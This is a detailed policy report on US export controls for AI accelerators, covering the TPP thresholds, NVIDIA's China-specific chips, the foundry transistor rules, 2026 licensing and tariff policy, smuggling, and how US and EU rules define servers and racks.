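A company that manufactures or packages chips for others may not know their TPP, because the customer designed them and a dishonest customer could understate their speed. Since January 2025, BIS has required these companies to presume that any "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" they want to export is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a, unless they can show otherwise. The quoted term covers a broad category of chips based on the 16/14 nanometre node.

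The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s 2025 text gives them three ways to do so. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can supply a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density. Otherwise, the manufacturer can package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can make the same attestation.

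The manufacturer can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the maximum transistor density of the manufacturing process. This usually overestimates the count, so a chip whose estimate is below the limit is safely below it. If the estimate is close to the limit, the manufacturer can get a more exact count from the design file. At the H100's average transistor density, a chip would reach 30 billion transistors at about 305 square millimetres.

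Transistor count is a crude substitute for TPP, since a chip can use transistors for many things besides AI. But a manufacturer can count them without trusting its customer. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adjusted this system twice in 2026. In April, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December. In November, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for some chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located.

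### What the score leaves out

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed. Chips often run slower than this because they have to wait for data from memory.

The H20 is the clearest example. It has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory transfers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the main server version of the H100. When a language model with 70 gigabytes of parameters writes for a single user, the chip has to read nearly all of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Memory speed limits the H100 to about 48 tokens per second on this task, while the uncontrolled H20 could reach 57.

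The ranking changes when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Training is similar, so TPP is a better guide to training than to running a finished model. TPP therefore suits BIS's stated aim in 2023 of controlling chips useful for training advanced AI. It is less suitable if the concern is how many people or programs can use a model after training.

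The US government has responded to this weakness without changing the formula. NVIDIA disclosed in April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then made memory bandwidth an explicit criterion in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). From January 2026, BIS would consider applications to export a chip from the United States to China case by case if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to other conditions. BIS would normally refuse applications for chips that exceeded either limit.

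The score also leaves out the connections between chips, though they matter a great deal when thousands of chips train one model. The 2023 rule is confusing on this point. A commenter had asked for a clearer definition of the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the measure of a chip's connections in the 2022 entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was keeping the measure in the revised 3A090, but the revised entry doesn't contain it. The measure remains in 3A991.p, with a threshold of 150 gigabytes per second.

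Software also affects how fast a chip runs in practice. If one developer gets 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed and another gets 20 per cent, the first has in effect twice as many chips, but the TPP is the same. Better software can speed up a chip years after its export.

In its 2023 replies to comments on 3A090, BIS focused mainly on making the calculation clear and did not address memory bandwidth, software or achieved speed. The 2022 entry had multiplied bit length by trillions of operations per second without defining "operation", and a commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed and wrote the new formula with one of its technical advisory committees. Another commenter asked for a practical manual, because programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate until someone configures them. BIS considered a guide but decided a simpler formula would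 be better.

TPP has a stronger defence than the one BIS offered. A chip's achieved speed depends on the buyer's model, program and skill, which an exporter can't know before shipment. A score based on achieved speed would need an agreed test program, and manufacturers would have a reason to make their chips perform badly on it. The score would also change with every software update. Peak speed avoids these problems, and it can only overstate the arithmetic speed a chip achieves, since no software can make a chip exceed its true peak.

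This defence doesn't work for memory bandwidth, which is also fixed at the factory and listed on data sheets. BIS's 2026 definition shows that regulators can specify it. The definition counts all bandwidth between the processor and its memory chips, inside or outside the package, except what the exporter already counts as interconnect bandwidth. Adding memory bandwidth to 3A090 would be harder than adding it to a licence policy, because the entry covers many kinds of chip and a new threshold could bring in products of little use for AI. But the omission is a choice about the scope of the controls, and BIS could change it.

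For exports to China under the January 2026 policy, BIS also no longer relies only on the manufacturer's figures. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the applicant stated. Testing can easily reveal a chip that is faster than its specifications, but a test program rarely reaches a chip's theoretical maximum. To confirm that maximum, the laboratory would also need to establish how many processing units work and how fast their clock can run.

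## How the chip thresholds changed and how chip makers responded

After BIS issued its first rule for AI chips in 2022, NVIDIA designed two chips for the Chinese market to fall just outside the rule's thresholds. It did the same with the H20 after BIS set new thresholds in 2023. Both times, NVIDIA slowed only the part of the chip that the rule measured. BIS has since extended its controls to memory and tightened them on chips that foundries make for other companies.

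### The 2022 test and the A800 and H800

In August 2022 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The letter also applied to any later chip that matched the A100 in both peak speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth. In October, BIS wrote a general rule along the same lines. As first published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

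- Its connections to other chips, not counting volatile memory (working memory that loses its contents without power), could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total, in both directions together.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by bit length, was at least 4,800.

NVIDIA's A100, launched in 2020, has NVLink connections that carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a speed score of 4,992. BIS had in effect set its thresholds just low enough to cover the chip.

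Including bandwidth made sense because developers train large models across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow connections is less useful for this work. The condition also kept fast gaming graphics cards out of the entry, because they have no comparable connections.

But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA could sell a chip that failed one. Its A800, released in November 2022, matched the A100's arithmetic speed, but its NVLink carried 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023 with the H100's arithmetic speed and the same 400 gigabytes per second over NVLink, down from the H100's 900. The rule counted every connection, so the PCIe link added 64 gigabytes per second to the A800's total and 128 to the H800's. The totals were 464 and 528, both under the threshold of 600.

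The H800's speed score was more than three times BIS's threshold, but NVIDIA could sell it to China without a licence under 3A090. In principle, NVIDIA could have kept raising the chip's arithmetic speed indefinitely. But it could not have sold an ordinary A100 with a software limit that the buyer could remove, because the entry also covered chips "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

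Chinese developers trained large models despite the slower connections. DeepSeek, for example, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent, for moving data between chips. They would probably have needed some of those units for this on H100s too, so the restriction accounts for only part of the 15 per cent. Less skilled engineers might have lost more processing capacity to the restriction.

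### The 2023 rule and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That description fits the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the bandwidth condition and controlled chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density instead. Because the A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the A100 and H100, they fell under 3A090.a.

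The new formula also removed an ambiguity. The 2022 rule defined an operation's bit length as that of its longest input or output. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers and produce a 32-bit result, so on a literal reading they would have had twice the score that BIS's own worked example implied. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

In 2022 BIS included a separate calculation for analogue processors, which represent numbers as signal levels, and listed unusual designs such as photonic ones. But the simpler 2023 entry requires at least one digital processing unit, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover a purely analogue chip, however fast.

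Some companies had asked BIS for longer delays before new rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, and it put most of the 2023 rule into effect after 30 days. But Chinese companies had already been able to buy A800s and H800s legally for about a year.

NVIDIA then produced three data-centre chips for China, each of which avoided the new thresholds in a different way. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 needed for one paragraph of 3A090.b, and its density is too low for the other. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, slightly below the limit of 3.2. The L2 has a density of about 5.2, but its TPP is only 1,544, and 3A090.b does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density.

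NVIDIA also modified a gaming card for China. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, above the limit of 4,800 that applies even to consumer cards, so NVIDIA made the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. A data-centre chip with the RTX 4090 D's specifications would fall under 3A090.a, because its performance density is well above 5.92.

Comparing the two generations of redesigned chips shows how closely NVIDIA followed the rules. Bandwidths here are in gigabytes per second:

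| Chip | TPP | NVLink bandwidth | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

After BIS stopped limiting the speed of connections between chips, NVIDIA restored full connection speed and reduced computing power instead. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which made the H20 unusually good at running trained models.

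### The December 2024 control on memory

A Chinese company that designs its own accelerators still needs high-bandwidth memory. In 2024, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of it. That December, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on the memory itself, now in 3A090.c.

The limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre prevents manufacturers from avoiding the rule by making smaller stacks and selling more of them, as they might have done if BIS had limited the bandwidth of each stack. Performance density works in much the same way for processors.

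The threshold also separates high-bandwidth memory from the memory on ordinary graphics cards. A typical GDDR6 chip transfers 64 gigabytes per second and its package measures 168 square millimetres, so its density is about 0.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. It would need to be about five times as fast to reach the limit.

The entry does not separately cover memory already packaged with a processor. So in early 2025 NVIDIA could still sell China an H20 with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, even though a memory maker would have needed a licence to ship the same stacks on their own.

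BIS also changed how it identifies factories able to make advanced memory, which face limits on the equipment they can buy. In 2022 it used the manufacturing generation, "18 nanometre half-pitch or below". In December 2024 it replaced this with two measurements taken from an industry roadmap: a memory cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, or a memory density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

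Six weeks later BIS corrected the two limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained that the roadmap described a theoretical model and that the memory factories actually made in that generation was less compact, so some factories it meant to cover fell outside the definition. A physical measurement is more precise than the name of a manufacturing generation, but is only useful if checked against real products. BIS also added a third test, for more than 3,000 vertical connections through each die, which are a feature of stacked memory.

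### The foundry presumption

Chinese companies can also design an accelerator and pay a foreign foundry to make it. Since 2022, US rules have covered many chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. Foundries such as TSMC therefore have to know whether a customer's design reaches the thresholds.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat it as a warning sign if a product contained more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later found several problems with this test. Chips with fewer transistors could also meet the thresholds in 3A090. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts also prevented the foundry from examining the design file.

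In late 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. It matched one that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. BIS put Sophgo on its list of restricted companies in January 2025.

The same month, BIS reversed the burden of proof by introducing the presumption that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a. A statement from an approved or authorised designer can overcome it, and so can a transistor count if the foundry or an approved company packages the chip. These limits apply to the count:

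| When the export is completed | With high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The count covers everything in the finished package, so splitting a processor into several small dies doesn't lower it if they are packaged together. BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 designers, including NVIDIA, Apple and Google's parent company Alphabet. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries could be "authorised" without prior vetting if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry had to report this information to BIS every quarter.

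A chip under the transistor limit can still fall under 3A090.a, although BIS considered a package under that limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. For example, a chip with an eighth of the H100's circuits would have only about 10 billion transistors, but 3A090.a would cover it because it would have a TPP of 1,979 and the same performance density as the H100, 19.4. It would need a licence wherever 3A090.a requires one, but a foundry that relied on the transistor count could miss it. The buyer would need eight of these chips, plus the boards and networking to connect them, to match one H100.

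In November 2026 BIS narrowed the routes for chip designers in places where AI chips need an export licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. BIS said it aimed to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced foundries in third countries. The rule calls the chips "SI semiconductors", after an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

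*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), published in South Korea's Electronic Times, reported that BIS had sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies. Foundries had used this route to handle orders from third-country designers quickly, and the US government feared that Chinese companies were placing such orders through shell companies. The article warned that the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms.

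Before November, it was sufficient for a trusted packager to report a low enough transistor count, regardless of who had designed the chip. Morrison Foerster noted that for some designers that are neither approved nor authorised, the outcome now depends on where they or their parent companies are based.

### The 2025 licence requirement for the H20

The US government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 by informing NVIDIA that it needed a licence, without changing 3A090. BIS has several powers to impose licence requirements in this way. One, which it created in 2022, covers exports related to supercomputers and chip manufacturing and lets it notify a single company that a licence is required. An official can give this notice orally if a written notice follows within two working days.

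The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's bandwidth, so it addressed the features that TPP had missed. It led NVIDIA to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and related purchase commitments.

NVIDIA then started another redesign. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a new chip for China, the RTX 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory with a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. The limit the government had set in April was reportedly 1,400.

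By then US policy was changing again. In the summer of 2025 the government agreed to license H20 sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP.

### Case-by-case review for China

BIS put the new policy into its regulations in January 2026. Until then it had normally refused applications to export chips like the H200 to China. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The thresholds in 3A090 stayed the same, so exporters still need a licence for these chips.

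BIS named two chips that qualify, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of about 20,900, which is less than 1 per cent below the TPP limit. NVIDIA's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far over the limit.

An exporter must meet several conditions besides the two ceilings. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Sales to China must not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers need. The buyer must not be a military user. The exporter must also describe the security at the buyer's site and list certain customers who will use the chips remotely.

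For each product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China and Macau together could receive up to 500,000. MI325X exports would not count towards the H200 limit, because each product has its own.

Applicants must also state the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the policy does not limit it. BIS had limited interconnect bandwidth in 2022 and dropped that limit in 2023.

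The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for the same chips if they are shipped to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, or sold to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

The requirement to ship from the United States fits with a 25 per cent tariff that Trump imposed in the same month. The tariff uses the same two measures, but with floors as well as ceilings:

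| Tariff band | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Over 14,000 and under 17,500 | Over 4,500 and under 5,000 | H200 |
| Upper | Over 20,800 and under 21,100 | Over 5,800 and under 6,200 | MI325X |

The tariff exempts chips imported for American data centres, among others, so it falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. The bands are narrow enough to pick out individual products. The H20 is well outside both bands, even though it qualifies for case-by-case review.

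### Redesign and smuggling

The 2023 rule worked much better than the 2022 one at restricting training chips, though it did not end legal redesigns. NVIDIA introduced the H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090 D after the 2023 rule, but it could no longer sell China a full-speed training chip by slowing down some other part of it. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H800.

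There is good evidence of smuggling. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security described "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and acknowledged that its rules had not entirely prevented diversion. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

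The 2023 definition probably increased demand for smuggled chips, because it removed the A800 and H800 as legal alternatives, but smugglers had reason to bring in A100s and H100s from 2022 onwards. In October 2023, BIS was already citing reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad. No reliable series of estimates covers the years before and after the rule, so it is hard to show that the definition caused the smuggling.

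A better formula would not stop smuggling, because smuggled chips are usually well above the thresholds already. BIS has increasingly turned to other methods. Its November 2026 rule adds licence requirements for countries with a high risk of diversion and restricts remote access to data centres.

### Whether to update the thresholds

Chip companies have long argued that fixed thresholds become outdated. The main threshold of 4,800 was 96 per cent of the A100's TPP, but it is only about 13 per cent of the B200's. The RTX 4090, a consumer product, passed it in 2022, and its successor, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700. Under the old computer controls, ordinary desktops similarly overtook limits that officials had written for supercomputers.

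Companies also worry about losing sales to foreign competitors. In the comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American products. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Other commenters wanted BIS to consult industry before setting thresholds, to avoid mistakes. The details still cause difficulty. In its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS a series of questions about specific provisions of the foundry rule.

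Whether an old threshold is a bad one depends on its purpose. If the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind, the threshold should rise as American chips improve. Its age is irrelevant if the aim is to prevent China from training models with dangerous military uses, and it might even need to fall, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. BIS has given both reasons, saying it wants to deny China chips that are useful for training advanced models and to prevent China from surpassing the United States.

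The industry's argument is strongest for consumer chips. BIS partly accepted it in 2023 by exempting chips not meant for data centres from the lower thresholds, but it kept the limit of 4,800 for all chips. The argument is weaker for data-centre chips, because an H100 can still train a model as well as it could before NVIDIA sold faster chips.

BIS has tried two ways of keeping limits up to date. The transistor limits for chips without high-bandwidth memory rise on a schedule, which gives foundries time to plan but requires BIS to guess how the technology will develop. The limit on the number of chips exported to China is a share of American sales, so it adjusts automatically. However, BIS would still have to revise the TPP and bandwidth ceilings to allow exports of a newer model.

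Frequent changes to the thresholds also make it harder for chip makers to plan products that comply, because a chip takes years to design. But knowing the thresholds in advance allowed NVIDIA to place the H20 32 points below a limit. The government could make such precise redesigns riskier by intervening whenever a new chip came too close to a limit, as it did in April 2025, but companies then could not know which products they would be allowed to sell.

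## How servers, racks and compute nodes are defined

US export rules classify an AI server by the chips inside it, with no separate score for the server itself, and one controlled accelerator is enough to make the server controlled. The European Union's energy rules define servers in much more detail but count only general-purpose processors, so a server with eight accelerators usually counts as a two-processor machine. Any rule that depends on counting servers is hard to apply to rack-scale systems.

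### ECCN 4A090

The US control-list entry for computers with AI chips is 4A090. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it originally covered computers, electronic assemblies and components containing chips controlled under 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the test more explicit in 2023, revising the entry to cover these items if they contain integrated circuits, "any of which meets or exceeds the limit in 3A090.a".

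The entry covers servers without using the word, because a complete server is a computer. It also covers a board with eight accelerators and no processor of its own, which is an assembly. BIS treats an assembly as the same thing as a component, meaning an item useful only together with an "end item". An exporter therefore gains nothing by shipping the boards separately for the buyer to put into servers.

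A server with eight H100s shows why BIS needs no separate threshold for servers. Each chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so the server's aggregate TPP is:

8 × 15,832 = 126,656

This total does not affect the classification. Each of the eight chips is far above the main threshold of 4,800, so any one of them is enough to bring the server under 4A090.

A threshold for the whole server would be easier to avoid. If BIS controlled only servers with an aggregate TPP of at least 100,000, a manufacturer could install six H100s in each one, totalling 94,992. Four of these servers would hold as many chips as three eight-chip servers, and none would need a licence as a server. The older computer controls had this weakness because their limit applied to each computer, so buyers could connect several smaller ones.

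The disadvantage of 4A090 is that it doesn't cover servers with many weaker chips. A server with eight H20s has an aggregate TPP of 18,944, more than a single H100, but it is not covered because no chip in it reaches the limit. It falls instead under 4A994.l, a lightly controlled entry for computers with less powerful chips. A threshold on aggregate TPP would cover this server, but the manufacturer could avoid it by selling the same chips in servers of four. If BIS is worried about H20s, changing the rule for the chip makes more sense.

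The 2023 text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Paragraph 4A090.a covered computers with chips that meet 3A090.a, and paragraph b was blank. Yet the licence exception in the same entry referred to 4A090 computers with 3A090.b chips, which the entry didn't otherwise cover. BIS filled in paragraph b in 2024.

Some desktop computers fall under 4A090 too. A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 is covered because its card is, although the exporter may be able to use the notification exception. A PC with the slower RTX 4090 D isn't covered, because 3A090's exclusion for consumer chips also applies to the computer.

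### The ".z" paragraphs

Many servers were already listed under other entries on the control list, for example because they encrypt data. In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore extended the new controls to any listed item that met the performance parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. Exporters objected that they would have to check the whole list. BIS agreed that the list needed a more conventional structure, and in 2023 it named nine entries and added a ".z" paragraph to each. It chose "z" because no entry was using that letter.

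Seven of the nine entries cover hardware, including 4A003 for computers with a high Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), 5A002 and 5A992 for equipment with encryption, and 3A001 for certain electronics. The other two, 5D002 and 5D992, cover software. A ".z" item fits the ordinary description in its entry and also reaches the AI parameters. Since 4A090 has no performance figure of its own, the test for a server always depends on the chips it contains.

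The server with eight H100s could be classified under several codes. If its accelerators share memory, its APP is about 160 weighted teraflops (WT), above the limit of 70 in 4A003, so it belongs in 4A003.z. Its encryption could put it in 5A002.z instead. But 5A002.a excludes general-purpose servers whose encryption follows published standards and is built into certain processors or operating systems, so that classification depends on details unrelated to AI. The AI-chip licence requirement applies under any of these codes.

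Entry 4A004 covers "systolic array computers" and "neural computers", names that misleadingly suggest AI accelerators. A systolic array computer must let the user control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. Google's TPU contains a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbours, but doesn't give the user that control. A neural computer must be able to change the connections between its parts in hardware. An ordinary accelerator doesn't qualify because it runs a neural network in software.

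The ".z" codes also help anyone who uses export records to count servers. Exporters normally give only the entry on American export declarations, which wouldn't distinguish an ordinary encrypted server in 5A002 from one containing H100s. Since 2023, they have also had to put the ".z" code at the start of the goods description. For 3A090, 4A090 and the seven hardware ".z" entries, they must put the classification on the commercial invoice too. An analyst who searched only for 4A090 would miss some AI servers, such as those classified under 5A002.z.

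### Controlled chips inside other equipment

Under a note to the Bureau of Industry and Security's export control entry 4A003, a computer takes the classification of the machine it is built into if the machine can't work without it and the computer is not a "principal element" of the machine. A computer is a principal element if it accounts for more than 35 per cent of the system's value. A $200,000 computer would be a principal element of a $500,000 medical scanner but not of a $1 million one.

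The 2023 text of 4A090 has no such note, so a manufacturer can't rely on this rule for a scanner computer that contains an H100. The status of the complete scanner is less clear, because 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components, and a scanner is arguably none of these. On a plain reading, the computer needs a licence if the manufacturer ships it as a spare part, but the whole machine may not. An exporter with expensive accelerators in an unusual product would do well to ask BIS for a classification.

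Classification is simpler if the surrounding equipment belongs to one of the nine entries. For example, an encryption device listed in 5A002 that contains an H100 falls under 5A002.z, even though its main purpose is to protect data.

US rules normally don't apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. Morrison Foerster reports that companies that know of a prohibited use can't rely on this allowance under the November 2026 data-centre control. The control applies to American accelerators even when a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own product.

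### European Union energy rules

The EU defines servers in rules meant to make them more efficient and easier to repair. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* (2019) describes a server as a computing product that "provides services and manages networked resources for client devices", mainly over a network. A server must also support server operating systems and error-correcting or buffered memory. All of its processors must share memory and be visible to a single operating system or hypervisor (software that divides a computer among several operating systems).

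In this regulation, "processor" means the general-purpose CPU. An accelerator is an "auxiliary processing accelerator", defined as "a specialized processor and associated subsystem that provide an increase in computing capacity". It can't run a server without a CPU. The regulation excludes servers with more than four processor sockets. A typical server with eight H100s has only two, but if accelerators counted as processors, it would exceed the limit and none of the regulation would apply to it.

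The regulation also excludes several kinds of specialised equipment and "large servers", which fill one or more racks and have at least 32 input and output slots. The servers it still covers are roughly those that the European Commission's *Servers and Data Storage Products* calls medium-sized.

In the EU, servers with one or two sockets must meet idle power limits and minimum efficiency levels. The idle limit starts at 38 watts for an ordinary two-socket server and rises with its memory, drives and other parts. The European Commission exempted servers with integrated accelerators and high-performance computing (HPC) servers from both requirements, rather than adding an idle power allowance for accelerators. Both types of server must still follow the rules on power supplies, repair and data deletion.

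Neither exemption clearly applies to the eight-H100 server, though the manufacturer could argue for either. An integrated accelerator is built into the motherboard or the CPU package, and an expansion accelerator is on a card in an expansion slot. The main server version of the H100 is on a separate board, so it meets neither definition. The HPC exemption expressly includes machines for deep learning, but only if they consist of "multiple computing nodes, clustered primarily to increase computational capability". A server with eight accelerators is a single node.

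The definition of a "server product family" has a similar gap. Manufacturers can report data for a family by giving figures for its low-end and high-end configurations. Servers in a family must have the same chassis and motherboard combination, the same power supplies and the same number of CPU sockets, among other things, but the definition doesn't require the same number of accelerators. In a set of answers on the regulation, the European Commission (2020) addressed the meaning of "hardware configurations" in this definition, but noted that only the European Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law.

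The European Commission defines a "multi-node server" as at least two independent nodes that share a box and a power supply. The nodes must not be hot-swappable, meaning replaceable while the system is running. The tester measures the idle power of the whole box and divides it by the number of nodes. A manufacturer therefore can't meet the idle power limit by counting four servers as one, and won't fail it just because they share a box.

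The European Commission was due to assess the regulation by March 2022, including its definitions and its treatment of HPC servers and integrated accelerators. *Servers and data storage products*, from Slovenia's chamber of commerce (GZS), lists the regulation as still under review.

### International standards and NIST's guide

International standards describe AI hardware mainly to give engineers a common vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines general terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning" but is little help in deciding what counts as a server. ISO/IEC TR 17903, published in 2024, surveys the devices that run machine learning and the characteristics that affect their performance. It covers these devices more than the servers that hold them, and as a technical report it sets no requirements for manufacturers.

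IEEE 2937, a 2022 standard, sets out tests and metrics for comparing the performance of single servers, clusters and HPC installations used for AI. Such a benchmark is more useful to a buyer than to an export official, since a manufacturer could tune its server to score badly to avoid export controls. The EU's server regulation addresses the opposite kind of manipulation by banning products that detect a test and change their behaviour to score better.

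The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes nodes by their role. Its 2024 guide to high-performance computing security divides a system into zones. Compute nodes, connected by fast networks, run the main calculations. Users log in and move data through other nodes, and administrators have their own management servers. A compute node may or may not contain accelerators. A rule that counted every node in a cluster would therefore include many machines that do no AI calculations.

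### One rack, many possible counts

NVIDIA's GB200 rack has 72 accelerators in 18 trays, and each tray runs its own operating system. The number of units in the rack depends on what one counts:

| Basis of the count | Units in the rack |
|---|---|
| Products ordered | 1 |
| Groups connected by NVLink | 1 |
| Trays, or compute nodes | 18 |
| General-purpose processors | 36 |
| Accelerator packages | 72 |
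| Accelerator dies | 144 |

A buyer may order one rack, which programmers may treat almost as one accelerator and the data centre's inventory lists as 18 servers. The number of accelerators also depends on whether one counts packages or the two large dies in each package. In 2025 NVIDIA counted dies when it announced its next generation of racks as "NVL144", but it later went back to counting packages and called them "NVL72".

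EU law is also unclear on whether a rack is one server or many. Its basic definition requires all of a server's processors to be visible to one operating system or hypervisor, which makes each tray a server. But the rack resembles an HPC server, since it consists of many nodes with fast connections. It might also be a multi-node server if its trays aren't hot-swappable. The regulation uses "server" both for a single node and for a machine made of several nodes. This ambiguity mattered less when the largest common multi-node machine was a box with four nodes.

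Whether the tray or the rack counts as the computer can affect classification under the older US computer controls. Each GB200 accelerator performs roughly 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second. With the weight of 0.3 for ordinary processors, the four in a tray have an APP of about 48 WT, below the limit of 70. If all 72 share memory, the rack counts as one computer with an APP of about 864 WT. By contrast, 4A090 covers both the tray and the rack because every accelerator in the rack is far above the chip threshold.

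The switches that connect the trays are harder to classify. They contain no controlled accelerators, so 4A090 doesn't cover them if they ship on their own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's entry 4A003.g covers equipment that combines the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second, but excludes internal connections. An NVLink link in this rack carries about 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the switches seem to fall under 4A003.g if the 18 trays count as separate computers, but not if the whole rack counts as one computer.

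### Limits in servers, chips or TPP

Suppose a government required companies to report any installation with 100 or more servers. The table shows how much hardware that could mean, using a TPP of about 40,000 for each GB200 accelerator, which is slightly faster than the stand-alone B200:

| What counts as one server | Accelerators in 100 servers | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 tray with two accelerators | 200 | 8 million |
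| H100 server with eight accelerators | 800 | 12.7 million |
| GB200 tray with four accelerators | 400 | 16 million |
| GB200 rack with 72 accelerators | 7,200 | 288 million |

The largest total is 36 times the smallest. If a company could count each rack as one server, it could install 99 racks, with 7,128 accelerators, without having to report anything. The term "server" is even harder to apply to Huawei's Atlas 950, whose largest version has 8,192 accelerators. Chinese national standards define an AI server, but a foreign regulator that adopted their definition would still have to decide how to count a supernode.

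A limit of 800 accelerators would not depend on how the manufacturer arranged them in trays and racks. It would still become stricter or looser as chips changed. For example, 800 GB200 accelerators have about two and a half times the TPP of 800 H100s. The regulator would also have to specify whether to count packages or dies.

Aggregate TPP avoids both problems. A GB200 rack totals about 2.9 million whether it is counted as one server or 18, and counting each package as two dies doesn't change the sum. BIS used this measure for its November 2026 control on remote access. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s or 300 GB200 accelerators in any number of servers.

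Aggregate TPP also does not measure how quickly chips can exchange data, which is the purpose of a rack-scale system. Nine ordinary servers holding 72 of the accelerators used in the GB200 rack would have the same aggregate TPP as the rack, but data would travel between the servers much more slowly than within the rack. A large AI model that needs constant communication between chips would therefore run better in the rack. A regulator who wants to capture that advantage has to add a condition on network speed.

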